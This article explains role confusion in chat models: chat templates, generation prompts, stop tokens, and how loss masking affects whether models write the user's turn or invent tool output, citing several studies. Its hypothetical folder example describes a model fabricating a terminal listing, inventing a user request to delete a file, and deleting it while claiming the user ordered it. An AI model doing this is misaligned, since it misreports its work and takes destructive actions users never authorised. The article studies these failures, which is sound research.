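# Role confusion in chat models: why they write the user's messages and invent tool output

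## What does a chat model see when it takes part in a conversation?

Role confusion is a group of errors in which a chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, mixes up its own part in a conversation with someone else's. It may write the user's next message, report the output of a program that never ran, or treat words it wrote earlier as something the user told it. These mistakes look strange to anyone used to a chat window, where each speaker's messages appear in separate bubbles. The model instead receives the conversation as one long sequence of text with markers in it. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), instructions, questions, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning all reach it "as a single continuous stream of tokens".

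### Predicting the next token

Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

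P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for the speaker, so the model can distinguish speakers only from the tokens themselves.

OpenAI's documentation for harmony, the conversation format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, includes a sample reply in raw form, as a list of numbers. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4." is represented by the eight numbers 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The next number, 200002, is reserved in the vocabulary for the end of a reply.

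Training usually begins with a huge body of ordinary text. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *The persona selection model* that the model learns at this stage to predict how a document continues from its opening, and that the documents include books, news articles, code and conversations on web forums. The result is a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. If it receives the first half of an interview, it will write more questions as well as more answers, since both belong to the document.

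Developers then train the base model further on conversations. According to Anthropic, the product that people use comes from having the model complete the "Assistant" turns in dialogues between a user and an assistant. A setting called the loss mask determines which tokens of those dialogues the model learns to predict. With or without chat training, the model continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company whose software library many developers use to run open models, calls this the critical insight about chat models.

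### From a list of messages to one string

Programmers usually keep a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The role is the party the message belongs to, commonly system (directions from the developer), user, assistant (the model) or tool (a program such as a terminal or a search engine). A rule called the chat template converts the list into one string of tokens and puts a role tag at the start of a message to show the role of the text that follows.

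Every model family has its own template. Hugging Face shows the same short chat prepared for two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were both fine-tuned from the same base model. The Mistral template puts an opening and a closing instruction marker around each user message and marks the assistant's text only with an end marker. The Zephyr template puts a tag with the speaker's role before every message and an end marker after it. Hugging Face warns that these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A model learns what its own tags signal only from training examples that contain them.

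Most of these markers are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose. If a user types the characters that spell out a marker, the software should encode them as ordinary text, not as the special token. This makes a special token a better boundary than a plain-text label such as "Human:", which anyone can type and which appears in many ordinary documents.

Take a small example. A developer has connected a chat model to a terminal, and a user wants to know which files are in a folder. Stored as a list, the conversation comes to five messages:

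1. A system message with the developer's instruction to help with files on this computer.
2. A user message with the question about the folder.
3. An assistant message that contains a request to run `ls`, the terminal command for listing a folder's contents.
4. A tool message with the terminal's output, the names of two files.
5. An assistant message that gives the user the answer.

The model cannot run `ls`. It can only write text that asks for it, and separate software, called the harness, has to notice the request and act on it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the harness as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, but notes that usage varies. Some people use the word for everything around the model, including the part that builds its input. That broader sense is the useful one for tracking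 who writes what.

The table below shows the same conversation written as the string that a gpt-oss model would process, with the special tokens described in words. The string is slightly simplified. A real one would also include a description of the terminal tool, and OpenAI's format puts the developer's instructions in a "developer" message separate from the system message.

| Stretch of the string, in order | Who put it there |
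|---|---|
| Start marker, the word "system", message marker, "Help with files on this computer.", end marker | Harness |
| Start marker, the word "user", message marker, "Which files are in this folder?", end marker | Harness, around the words the user typed |
| Start marker, the word "assistant" | Harness (the generation prompt) |
| Channel marker, the word "analysis", message marker, "I need to list the folder.", end marker | Model |
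| Start marker, the word "assistant", channel marker, the word "commentary" with the terminal's name as addressee, message marker, the command `ls`, call marker | Model |
| Start marker, the terminal's name with the assistant as addressee, channel marker, the word "commentary", message marker, "notes.txt report.pdf", end marker | Harness, around the terminal's output |
| Start marker, the word "assistant" | Harness (the generation prompt again) |
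| Channel marker, the word "final", message marker, "There are two files, notes.txt and report.pdf.", return marker | Model |

The "channel" is a label inside an assistant message. OpenAI uses "analysis" for the model's private reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls and "final" for text that the user should read.

The model wrote less than half of these stretches, and the string has no record of which ones apart from the role tags. A tag shows the role someone assigned to a piece of text, which usually matches who produced it, but there are everyday exceptions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes how the harness of the company's coding agent inserts a message in the user's role that the user never typed, giving the current folder and the type of terminal. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that Claude's programming interface has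 no separate tool role and puts tool results inside user messages. A developer can also write the opening words of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. Hugging Face's example starts the reply with the first characters of a data record so that the model fills in the rest in the same format.

Hugging Face's *Tool use* accidentally demonstrates the gap. The guide defines a temperature function that always returns 22, with a comment that a real one should probably get the actual temperature. When the model generates a call for the temperature in Paris, the sample code adds a hardcoded tool message containing "22" without running the function. The model's reply to the user then gives the temperature in Paris as 22°C. This is a good reply, because a tool message is supposed to hold what a tool returned, and the model has no other source for the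 temperature.

Roles also indicate how the model should treat the text. According to Ye and colleagues, a user tag marks outside text that needs a response, and an assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Text under a tool tag is material the model should use but not obey. OpenAI ranks the roles in its format for when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. This ranking is one reason it matters which role the model attributes a sentence to.

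### The generation prompt

Twice in the table, the harness wrote a start marker and the word "assistant" and then left the message empty. This is the generation prompt. It determines whose turn comes next, because once an assistant message is open, the most likely continuation is something an assistant would write.

Hugging Face's guide warns that without it the model "may get confused and do something strange", such as continuing the user's message instead of replying. In the folder example, the model might follow the question about the files with another about how large they are. The end marker has already closed the user's message, so the model would have to open a second user message or write on as if the marker were missing. Either could happen without any malfunction in the prediction, because the string stopped at a point where more than one party could come next.

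Hugging Face gives this as a practical warning and doesn't report how often the problem happens. Its standard text-generation tool adds the generation prompt by default when the last message comes from the user. Some models don't need one. In the guide's example, Llama has no special tokens before the assistant's reply, so the setting has no effect. For such a model, the end of the user's message presumably has to indicate that the assistant's reply comes next.

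In the table, the model closed the message after its private reasoning and opened another, writing the start marker and the word "assistant" itself rather than getting them from the generation prompt. OpenAI's format allows a model to produce several messages in one go. In the company's sample of raw output, the start marker is token 200006 and "assistant" is token 173781, an ordinary vocabulary entry that the model has to predict like any other word. "User" is in the vocabulary too, and although training makes it very unlikely at that position, the model can still produce it unless the software forbids it.

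### How a turn ends

A model can always predict another token, so a conversation works only if generation stops at the right moment, normally at an end-of-turn token. Each assistant reply in the model's training conversations ends with one, so the model learns to predict one when a reply looks complete, and the software stops generating as soon as it appears.

In OpenAI's format, two special tokens end the model's turn. The return marker closes a final answer, and control goes back to the user. The call marker closes a tool request, and control goes to the harness, which runs the command and adds the output. The ordinary end marker only separates messages, so the model can keep writing after it.

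Developers can also set a stop sequence, a string of text that makes the software end generation even if the model hasn't produced an end-of-turn token. An older version of Claude's tool format depended on one. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* told developers that Claude would stop after a function call and wait for the real result, "assuming you have the proper stop sequence in place". In that design, the surrounding software was at least partly responsible for the pause between the function call and its result.

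Current interfaces report why generation ended so the developer's program can determine who acts next. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons. A natural end of turn means the reply is ready for the user. A tool-use stop means the program should run the tool and send back the result. If the model hit a stop sequence, the interface reports which one. If the model reached the length limit, it hasn't finished, and its output may end partway through a tool call.

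Ending a turn is a prediction as well, and it depends on what the conversation looks like so far. Anthropic describes a fault in which Claude returns an empty reply, two or three tokens with no content, just after a tool result. One common cause is a developer who adds a line of text after every tool result. The history then shows the user speaking each time a tool has finished, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn to make room for the user. (Models can also fail in the other direction and carry on past the end.)

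The model has no memory between calls, and Anthropic instructs developers using Claude's API to send the full conversation history every time. Bolin describes the same cycle in Codex, where the harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the earlier input and queries the model again, until the model writes a message for the user without requesting another tool. When the user replies, the model receives the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. So when the model wrote the answer about the two files, its input included its own request for `ls`, which it read in the same way as the user's question.

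The text a chat model reads back may differ from what it wrote. OpenAI advises developers to replace the return marker with an ordinary end marker when they store a reply, and to drop the private reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given a final answer. The reasoning stays in while tool calls are still under way. In a long session, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. An early version had the model write a summary and used that as the new input.

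### Three ways to confuse the roles

The folder example has room for each kind of role confusion.

Suppose the model has finished its sentence about notes.txt and report.pdf and should now write the return marker. Instead, it writes an end marker, opens a new message with the word "user" in its header, and fills in a request to delete report.pdf. When a chat model writes text in the user's role like this, it is called user-turn generation. It counts as role confusion only when nobody asked for it, since developers sometimes want a model to play the user. If the software doesn't stop the model there, the model may answer the request it made up.

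Fabricated tool output can appear one step earlier, at the terminal call. After requesting `ls`, the model might keep writing and make up a listing, such as notes.txt and budget.xlsx, where the harness would have put the terminal's output. It can also skip the call and tell the user that it ran `ls` and found those files.

A model can mistake its own words for someone else's even when the harness has tagged every message correctly. For example, a model might remark in its first answer that report.pdf looks like a duplicate and could be deleted. Several messages later, it deletes the file and tells the user that this was the user's instruction. OpenAI ranks the user above the assistant, so this mistake would give the model's passing suggestion the authority of an order.

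Ye and colleagues use "role confusion" in a narrower sense, for untrusted text that imitates a role and so gains that role's authority. They are concerned with attackers, but the folder example has no attacker, and the error is in text the model wrote itself.

The software could have prevented both writing errors, the invented request and the invented terminal listing, by stopping generation at the right token. No stopping rule can prevent the reading error, in which the model misreads a correctly tagged history. The two kinds of error can also contribute to each other, because the model reads any invented user message left in the history on the next call.

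These errors are about where text came from, which makes them different from ordinary factual errors. If the terminal returns two file names and the model reports three, the content is wrong but the source is clear. A model that lists notes.txt and report.pdf without running anything has fabricated the output, even if its guess is correct. A request to delete a file is neither true nor false, so inventing one isn't a factual error either.

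Gareth Dwyer collected cases of Claude attributing its own instructions to the user. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he argues that this fault is "categorically distinct" from hallucination, the usual name for a model's confident false statements. That may be a little strong, since "You told me to delete it" is also a false statement, in this case about the conversation. But it can be checked by reading the user's messages, whereas checking a claim that the folder holds two files requires looking in the folder.

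## Why can a model trained to answer also write the other side?

A chat model can write the other side of a conversation because pretraining taught it to write every part in a dialogue before it learned to be an assistant. Fine-tuning on conversations then trains it heavily on the assistant's part, but in most documented recipes it doesn't directly train the model either to write the other parts or to avoid writing them.

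### Practice at every part

Suppose someone pastes a terminal session into a forum thread and asks why a command fails. The page contains the question, the commands, the terminal's output, a few replies and the original poster's follow-up. In pretraining, the model has to predict all of it, token by token. To do this well, it has to learn what commands tend to print and how people react to advice that didn't work.

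*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper on a new model design, gives the standard pretraining objective. At each position, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average loss over every token after the opening marker, whoever wrote it.

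Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, was pretrained on 13 trillion tokens and then given supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion, less than one percent as many, according to *CWM* (2025), the report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team. About 30 percent of the fine-tuning material repeated earlier data, partly so that the model would keep what it had learned. These token counts give an idea of how much practice at writing as other speakers a chat model starts with, but they don't prove that the ability survives, since a short fine-tuning run can change a model's behaviour a lot.

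### The masked loss

Supervised fine-tuning uses example conversations and the same next-token loss, with one addition. The loss mask gives each token a value m of 1 or 0, and only tokens with a 1 count:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

When m = 1 everywhere, this loss differs from the pretraining loss only in the averaging. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to use tools on images, uses a loss of this form and sets m to 0 for the user's words and the tools' output.

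The table applies the formula to two short exchanges in a simplified chat template. The answer "2 + 2 = 4." is eight tokens long in OpenAI's vocabulary, and "3 + 3 = 6." should be too.

| Stretch of the conversation, in order | m | Terms in L |
|---|---|---|
| User tag, "What is 2 + 2?", end-of-turn token | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant tag | 0 | 0 |
| "2 + 2 = 4." | 1 | 8 |
| End-of-turn token | 1 | 1 |
| User tag, "And 3 + 3?", end-of-turn token | 0 | 0 |
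| Assistant tag | 0 | 0 |
| "3 + 3 = 6." | 1 | 8 |
| End-of-turn token | 1 | 1 |

The loss has 18 terms, nine for each reply. Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to each of the eight tokens in the first answer, but only 0.5 to the end-of-turn token after it. That reply then contributes 8 × 0.105 + 0.693, or about 1.54. Nearly half of this comes from the end-of-turn token, so the largest single correction is to the model's prediction of where to stop. The user's second question contributes nothing, so L is the same whether the model gave "And" a probability of 0.2 or 0.00001.

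The assistant tag has m = 0 in the table because the harness normally supplies it. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the training code formats the conversation up to and including the generation prompt, counts the tokens, and ignores every prediction before that point. Training therefore covers the assistant's reasoning and answer but not the tag that opens them, so the model gets no practice at predicting whose turn it is.

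### What the mask leaves in place

Training only on assistant replies makes the model less likely to interrupt a reply with a user turn, but the effect fades once such interruptions are rare. The model's probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one, so raising the probability of the right token at each word of a reply lowers the others, including the user tag. With the usual softmax output layer, each training step lowers a wrong token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. A user tag with probability 0.1 in the middle of an answer is pushed down noticeably, while one with probability one in a million barely changes, and its probability never reaches zero.

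After the end-of-turn token, this pressure is gone. In the table, the user tag that follows the first reply has m = 0, and nothing follows the second reply. The model still computes probabilities for the next token in both places, but no term in the loss depends on them. If the software let the model continue, its text would come from pretraining and side effects of training on other tokens.

Training on answers is likely to affect how the model writes the other roles too, because the same weights handle every role. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* notes that user, system and tool tokens still feed into the model's internal state, and that gradients (the directions in which training changes the weights) flow back through them from the assistant's tokens. *EKLAV* (2026), which masks reasoning in its training examples, also notes that masking a token removes its direct loss but not its influence.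 A model has to read a question well to answer it, so training on answers changes how it processes questions. The formula doesn't determine whether this change makes the model better or worse at writing questions.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, with loss only on the tokens the agent had written. Afterwards, the models predicted the terminal's responses worse than the base model had. At the beginning of training, the gradients for the agent's actions and for the terminal's output pointed in similar directions, so learning one also helped with the other. The gradients soon became almost orthogonal, and this benefit stopped. The pretrained ability to predict the other side can therefore weaken when its tokens are masked from the loss. This decline is far from a complete loss of the ability,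 though, and user text may behave differently from terminal output.

A model can learn to continue after a token without learning to write it. For Code World Model, Meta added a special token to mark the start of reasoning and masked it in all the fine-tuning examples. *CWM* explains that the model didn't learn to generate the token, so by default it answered without reasoning. When the software inserted the token at the start of a reply, the model reasoned. The user tag is in a similar position under assistant-only loss, since the model sees it in every conversation but is never trained to write it. The comparison is loose, because Meta did train the model on the reasoning after its new token, whereas a model's skill at continuing after a user tag has to come from pretraining. Researchers have used that skill to look for memorised training examples. *Extracting alignment data in open models*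 (2025), for instance, gave OLMo 2 only the opening of its chat template, up to the user tag, and searched the continuations for them.

The mask is also applied by role, so it doesn't exclude user text inside an assistant message. A reply that begins "You asked whether report.pdf is a duplicate" repeats the user's words, and those words count in the loss. Models quote their users often enough that they still get some training in writing user-like text.

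A developer can also reverse the mask to train a model on the user's messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains models to play users with loss only on the users' messages in WildChat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and on the tokens that end those messages. It adds a special token for leaving the conversation, since real users eventually stop. The same transcripts and formula could train an assistant, because the values of m determine whose messages the model learns to write.

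### Training on the user's words as well

With m = 1 for every token, the model is trained to predict the whole conversation. In the example, that includes opening a user turn after the first reply and writing "And 3 + 3?". In transcripts with many turns, a user tag follows nearly every assistant message except the last, so the model should learn to predict one there with high confidence. Ordinary users might never notice, because the model is trained to end its reply with the end-of-turn token with or without the mask, and the software stops there.

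Developers have had reasons to train on the user's text as well, and there can be a lot of it. One dataset in Huerta-Enochian and Ko's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) averaged about 179 tokens of prompt and 15 of answer. If all tokens counted equally, the prompts would supply more than nine-tenths of the terms in the loss. The paper studies a compromise called the prompt loss weight, a number between 0 and 1 that replaces the zeros in the mask. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered this setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024, when the company removed it for unknown reasons.

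Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained two LLaMA models on three datasets with ten different prompt-loss weights, 60 runs in all, and scored each on 13 benchmarks. The weight made a statistically significant difference only for the dataset with short answers, where the best value was about 0.24. Small weights kept the model closer to its pretrained state, though the training loss was less steady. The benefit therefore seems to come from regularisation, not from stabilising training, as OpenAI had suggested it might.

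Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave the user's text the same weight as the answer in the training loss. On one dataset with long prompts and brief answers, this raised the model's win rate from 4.4 to 9.8 percent on AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares replies with those of an older model. On LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, the win rate barely changed (33.1 percent before, 32.9 after). Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting and say they aren't proposing a replacement for current fine-tuning. Their loss omits the template's own tokens, such as the user tag, so the model gets practice at writing what users write but not at opening a user's turn.

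A year later, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) made a stronger case against the standard mask in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They trained 525 models, covering 35 combinations of prompt weight and answer weight for each of 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. The standard loss never had the best average score in any pairing, and equal weight on all tokens won only one. These counts are weak evidence against the standard loss, because a setting picked at random from the 35 would also be expected to win fewer than one of the 15 pairings. The size of the gains is better evidence. The best combination beat the standard loss by more than 10 percent in six pairings, which is hard to attribute to luck, and by less than 5 percent in the other nine. Training on the prompts alone also often improved instruction following over the base model.

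Most published recipes from 2025 and 2026 still use the mask. *Motif 3* (2026) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) each describe training a language model with loss only on assistant text. For the version of Mellum 2 that reasons before it answers, only the final assistant turn counts toward the loss, so the developers split a long conversation into as many as five examples that end on different turns. In *NeoHorse-1* (2026), the loss covers reasoning, tool calls, visible responses and the token that ends a response. *Olmo 3* (2025) mentions masking as a difference between fine-tuning and pretraining but doesn't specify which tokens are masked.

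Motif 3 also learns to predict tokens beyond the next one, and its developers apply the mask to those predictions too. Without the mask, a prediction made from the last token of a reply could have part of the user's next message as its target. A developer could also train on the user's words by accident when using TRL, Hugging Face's training library, because assistant-only loss is an option that the developer has to switch on, according to the *TRL documentation*.

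*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that computing loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. These concerns are typical of the arguments for masking the prompt, which have little to do with role confusion.

No study seems to have measured whether the mask changes how often a model writes an unrequested user turn. Huerta-Enochian and Ko, Shi and colleagues, and Chatterjee and colleagues all trained models with and without loss on the prompt. They could have counted these turns, but they compared benchmark performance instead. Judging by the loss alone, the mask should make little difference while the model ends its turns properly and the software stops there. It should matter more if generation continues past the end-of-turn token, because a model trained on every token, including role tags, has been trained directly to predict what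 comes next. Both predictions are based only on the loss formula, and shared weights could make either one wrong.

### Masking tool output

In supervised fine-tuning, tool output is treated like user text. If the folder conversation were a training example, the assistant's request for `ls` would have m = 1 and the terminal's list of files would have m = 0.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to predict tool output. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. An attempt with tool calls also contains tokens the model didn't choose. Suppose the model sends a good query, a search engine returns three passages, and the final answer is right. Without a mask to exclude the passages, training would reward their text along with the query. *What Broke & Why*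 (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the model then learns to predict whatever the search tool returns, "as if it were the model's own choice".

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the mask in *Search-R1*. Their model writes a query between two search tags. At the closing tag, the software pauses generation, fetches three passages from Wikipedia and inserts them between information tags, and then the model continues. The mask removes the passages from the reward-based loss and from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the masked version scored higher on all seven sets of questions. Averaged across the sets, 43.1 percent of its answers were exactly correct, compared with 34.3 percent without the mask.

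The gap is clear, but it comes from one model and one training algorithm, PPO. When Jin and colleagues kept the mask and switched to GRPO, another common algorithm, the same base model scored 35.0 percent, so the algorithm mattered about as much as the mask. Even the unmasked model did better than a standard system that retrieves passages before answering (30.4 percent). The comparison measured only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the unmasked model would have invented more search results.

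It's also unclear why the mask helps. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents on the grounds that the model isn't supposed to generate them. But *SSRL* (2025) trains a model that has no search engine and writes its own search results between the information tags. Masking those results also improved performance, so the benefit there can't come from keeping someone else's text out of the loss. Part of the gain in Search-R1 may have the same unexplained cause.

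### Training on tool output on purpose

Meta took the opposite approach with Code World Model, because it wanted the model to predict what code does when it runs. Between general pretraining and fine-tuning, Meta added a training stage of 5 trillion tokens, about 30 percent of which were made for this purpose. One part of that data traces more than 120 million Python functions as they run, and the model learned to predict the local variables after each line. Another part is 3 million sessions in which an AI agent works on software bugs. The model learned to predict both the agent's commands and the computer's responses, although Meta masked a random half of the responses because they had little variety. Meta kept the sessions in which the agent failed, because the goal was for the model to learn how the environment behaves.

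During reinforcement learning, Meta masked the environment's tokens, as Jin and colleagues had done. The finished model can write out a program's execution step by step without running it. Meta presents its examples as early results, and they don't show how much of the model's coding ability comes from training on the computer's side of the exchange.

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which only the mask differed. They trained one version of each model on the agent's tokens alone and another on both those tokens and the terminal's output, which made up about 45 percent of the data. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5 percent of tasks per attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a terminal, when trained on agent tokens alone and 4.4 percent when trained on both. After identical reinforcement learning, the scores were 5.6 and 7.2 percent, respectively.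 Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were mixed. Training on both lowered the success rate per attempt from 12.3 to 11.0 percent but raised the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 23.6 to 27.0 percent. Each of the last two figures has a standard error of more than a point, which makes that gain less certain.

Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting the output preserves the model's knowledge of what commands do, which helps it explore in reinforcement learning. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In two text-based environments, it replaced the real responses in training with mismatched ones from the same environment. The resulting models predicted the environment with 15 to 62 percent lower accuracy than models trained on the real responses, yet they still did substantially better on their tasks than the base model.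 Some of the benefit of this kind of training probably comes from something other than knowledge of the environment.

Tool output also contains a lot of unpredictable content, such as ID numbers and random strings. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) points out that memorizing it uses up training effort without teaching the model anything about its actions. The paper replaces the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p for the environment's tokens. A token with probability 0.001 then has a loss of about 1 instead of 6.9, so it dominates training less.

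For role confusion, the worry is that a model trained directly on terminal output will produce it when it shouldn't, inventing a plausible ID number where the true one can't be guessed. Zhang and colleagues assume that a deployed agent never generates observations. That depends on the harness stopping the model after every tool call, and it doesn't cover a model that skips the call and describes the supposed result in its answer. Whether training on tool output makes either failure more common is an open question, as it is for user turns. Masking the output doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid these failures, because a model pretrained on millions of terminal logs can already predict roughly what `ls` might print.

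## What does a chat model write when it is given the user's turn?

A chat model given only an opening user tag will usually write a plausible request. It does much worse when the tag follows a finished answer, where it tends to repeat the original question or continue as the assistant. Researchers tested both cases by deliberately putting models in the user's role, so their results show what a model can write there but don't measure how often it writes the user's turn without being prompted to.

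### Requests from an empty conversation

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models only the tag that opens a user message. Each model wrote a request and closed the message. Software then added an assistant tag, and the model answered its own request.

Repeating this produced 3 million pairs of requests and answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter one. On a server with four GPUs, the smaller model took about an hour and a half to write its 3 million requests and another 50 hours to answer them. Xu and colleagues put the total cost at 12 cents per thousand pairs for the smaller model and $1.10 for the larger.

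More than half of the larger model's requests asked for information. Others wanted creative writing, advice, plans or help with maths. The requests were good enough to train on. A Llama 3 base model fine-tuned on 300,000 filtered pairs won 25.1 percent of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, while Meta's chat version of that model won 22.9 percent. It's less clear that a person would have typed them, since the quality ratings also came from a Llama model.

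Xu and colleagues report that the method works even on models whose fine-tuning excluded the user's words from the loss. They guessed that such models implicitly memorise the kinds of requests they saw in training, but did not pursue the idea further.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* followed up on the guess with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. An embedding model, which scores how close two texts are in meaning, found the nearest training example for each generated text. The nearest matches scored 0.892 on average when the model started from a user tag and 0.857 when it started from a bare start-of-text marker. The difference is modest, but some of the texts were near copies. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same sum and correct answer as a training example but different wrong options.

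Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This is odd because reinforcement learning rewards answers. Yet many of the questions became more probable during training, some rising from a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely cause is that both roles share the same weights.

What a model writes after a user tag doesn't always look like a user's message. In one sample from the same paper, Qwen2.5 wrote a message complaining about an error in some Python code and included the code, as a programmer might. In another, it began "Okay, so I need to figure out the value of the expression" and started solving a problem with nested square roots, the way a model reasons before it answers.

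Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they added a second user tag after the first answer to get longer conversations. The models, especially the smaller one, sometimes stopped writing as the user, and the researchers had to add a system prompt to keep them in that role.

### A user tag after an answer

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested this harder case in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*. They had a model answer a benchmark question, added a user tag after the answer, and let the same model continue. They tested 11 open-weight models: eight Qwen3.5 models, the two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), two versions of GPQA (expert-level science), and IFEval and IFBench (following precise instructions).

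A user turn counts as a genuine follow-up if it refers to, reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation. In the folder example, the assistant's last message was "There are two files, notes.txt and report.pdf." If the model then wrote "How big is report.pdf?" as the user, that would count. Asking again which files are in the folder wouldn't, and nor would an unrelated new task.

Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the outputs. On samples that people also labelled without seeing its verdicts, it agreed with them 90.5 percent of the time. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.726. For the type of failure it was only 0.481, so the breakdown of failures is less reliable than the follow-up rates. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't measure how well the human labellers agreed with each other, so it is hard to know how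 good 0.726 is.

The table gives results for the Qwen3.5 family as percentages. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities.

| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups on GSM8K, temperature 0 | Follow-ups on GSM8K, temperature 1 | Follow-ups on GPQA Diamond, temperature 1 | Follow-ups on IFBench, temperature 1 |
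|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 27.7 |
| 2 billion | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 21.7 |
| 4 billion | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 25.0 |
| 9 billion | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 36.0 |
| 27 billion | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 35.9 | 30.7 |
| 35 billion | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| 122 billion | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 25.3 |
| 397 billion | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 |

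Accuracy more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while follow-ups on GSM8K at temperature 0 never get above 1 percent. Other benchmarks have a few exceptions at that temperature, such as 13.1 percent for the 9-billion model on GPQA Diamond. Sampling at temperature 1 brings out many more follow-ups, but a bigger model still isn't reliably better at them. The 122-billion model did worse than the 0.8-billion one on all three tests. (The three largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, though the 397-billion one does too and did well.)

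Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the ability is latent in the Qwen models and that training hasn't made it their most likely behaviour. Some of the difference may also come from sampling at temperature 0, which takes the likeliest token at every step. There is only one way to repeat a prompt exactly, while the probability of following up on an answer is spread over a huge number of possible follow-ups. Temperature 0 therefore favours the copy, even if follow-ups are fairly common taken together. The temperature-1 figures are probably the better guide to what a model has retained, although they rest on a single generated turn per question.

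### What the failures look like

Each model family failed in a different way. The Qwen models repeated the original prompt in 78.5 percent of the turns the judge labelled, and another 16.6 percent were too short to mean anything. On GSM8K, the 27-billion-parameter model repeated the prompt every time. For example, it was asked how many of 20 arm-wrestling opponents John lost to if he beat 80 percent of them. It correctly answered 4, then wrote the user's next turn by copying the question verbatim.

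In 70.2 percent of the user turns it wrote, gpt-oss went over the assistant's answer again. After a problem about bolts of fibre, gpt-oss-120b opened its private "analysis" channel inside the user's turn and checked that its answer had the right layout. GLM-4.7 most often wrote planning notes (43 percent). In one case, after writing a résumé for a school leaver, it began the user's message with "Here's a thinking process that leads to the suggested resume".

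The same models occasionally wrote the user's turn correctly. GLM-4.7 wrote a short and a long cover letter, then replied as the user, "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further."

However, a turn can count as a genuine follow-up without sounding like a user. The judge accepted one in which gpt-oss-120b, again in its analysis channel, worked on the geometry of a molecule that the answer had left unresolved. The turn fits the definition because it builds on the conversation, but it is plainly the assistant still thinking. On GPQA Diamond at temperature 1, 47 percent of gpt-oss-20b's turns counted as genuine follow-ups, a higher share than for any Qwen model. It is hard to say how much of that is user-like text and how much is leftover reasoning.

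### Does the model react to the answer at all?

If the follow-up rate measures a reaction to the answer, damaging the answer should change the rate. Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off roughly the last quarter of each answer before adding the user tag. GLM-4.7's rate on GSM8K rose from 1 to 55 percent, and the model wrote user turns such as "Complete your answer." The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0 to 24.2 percent, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at 0.

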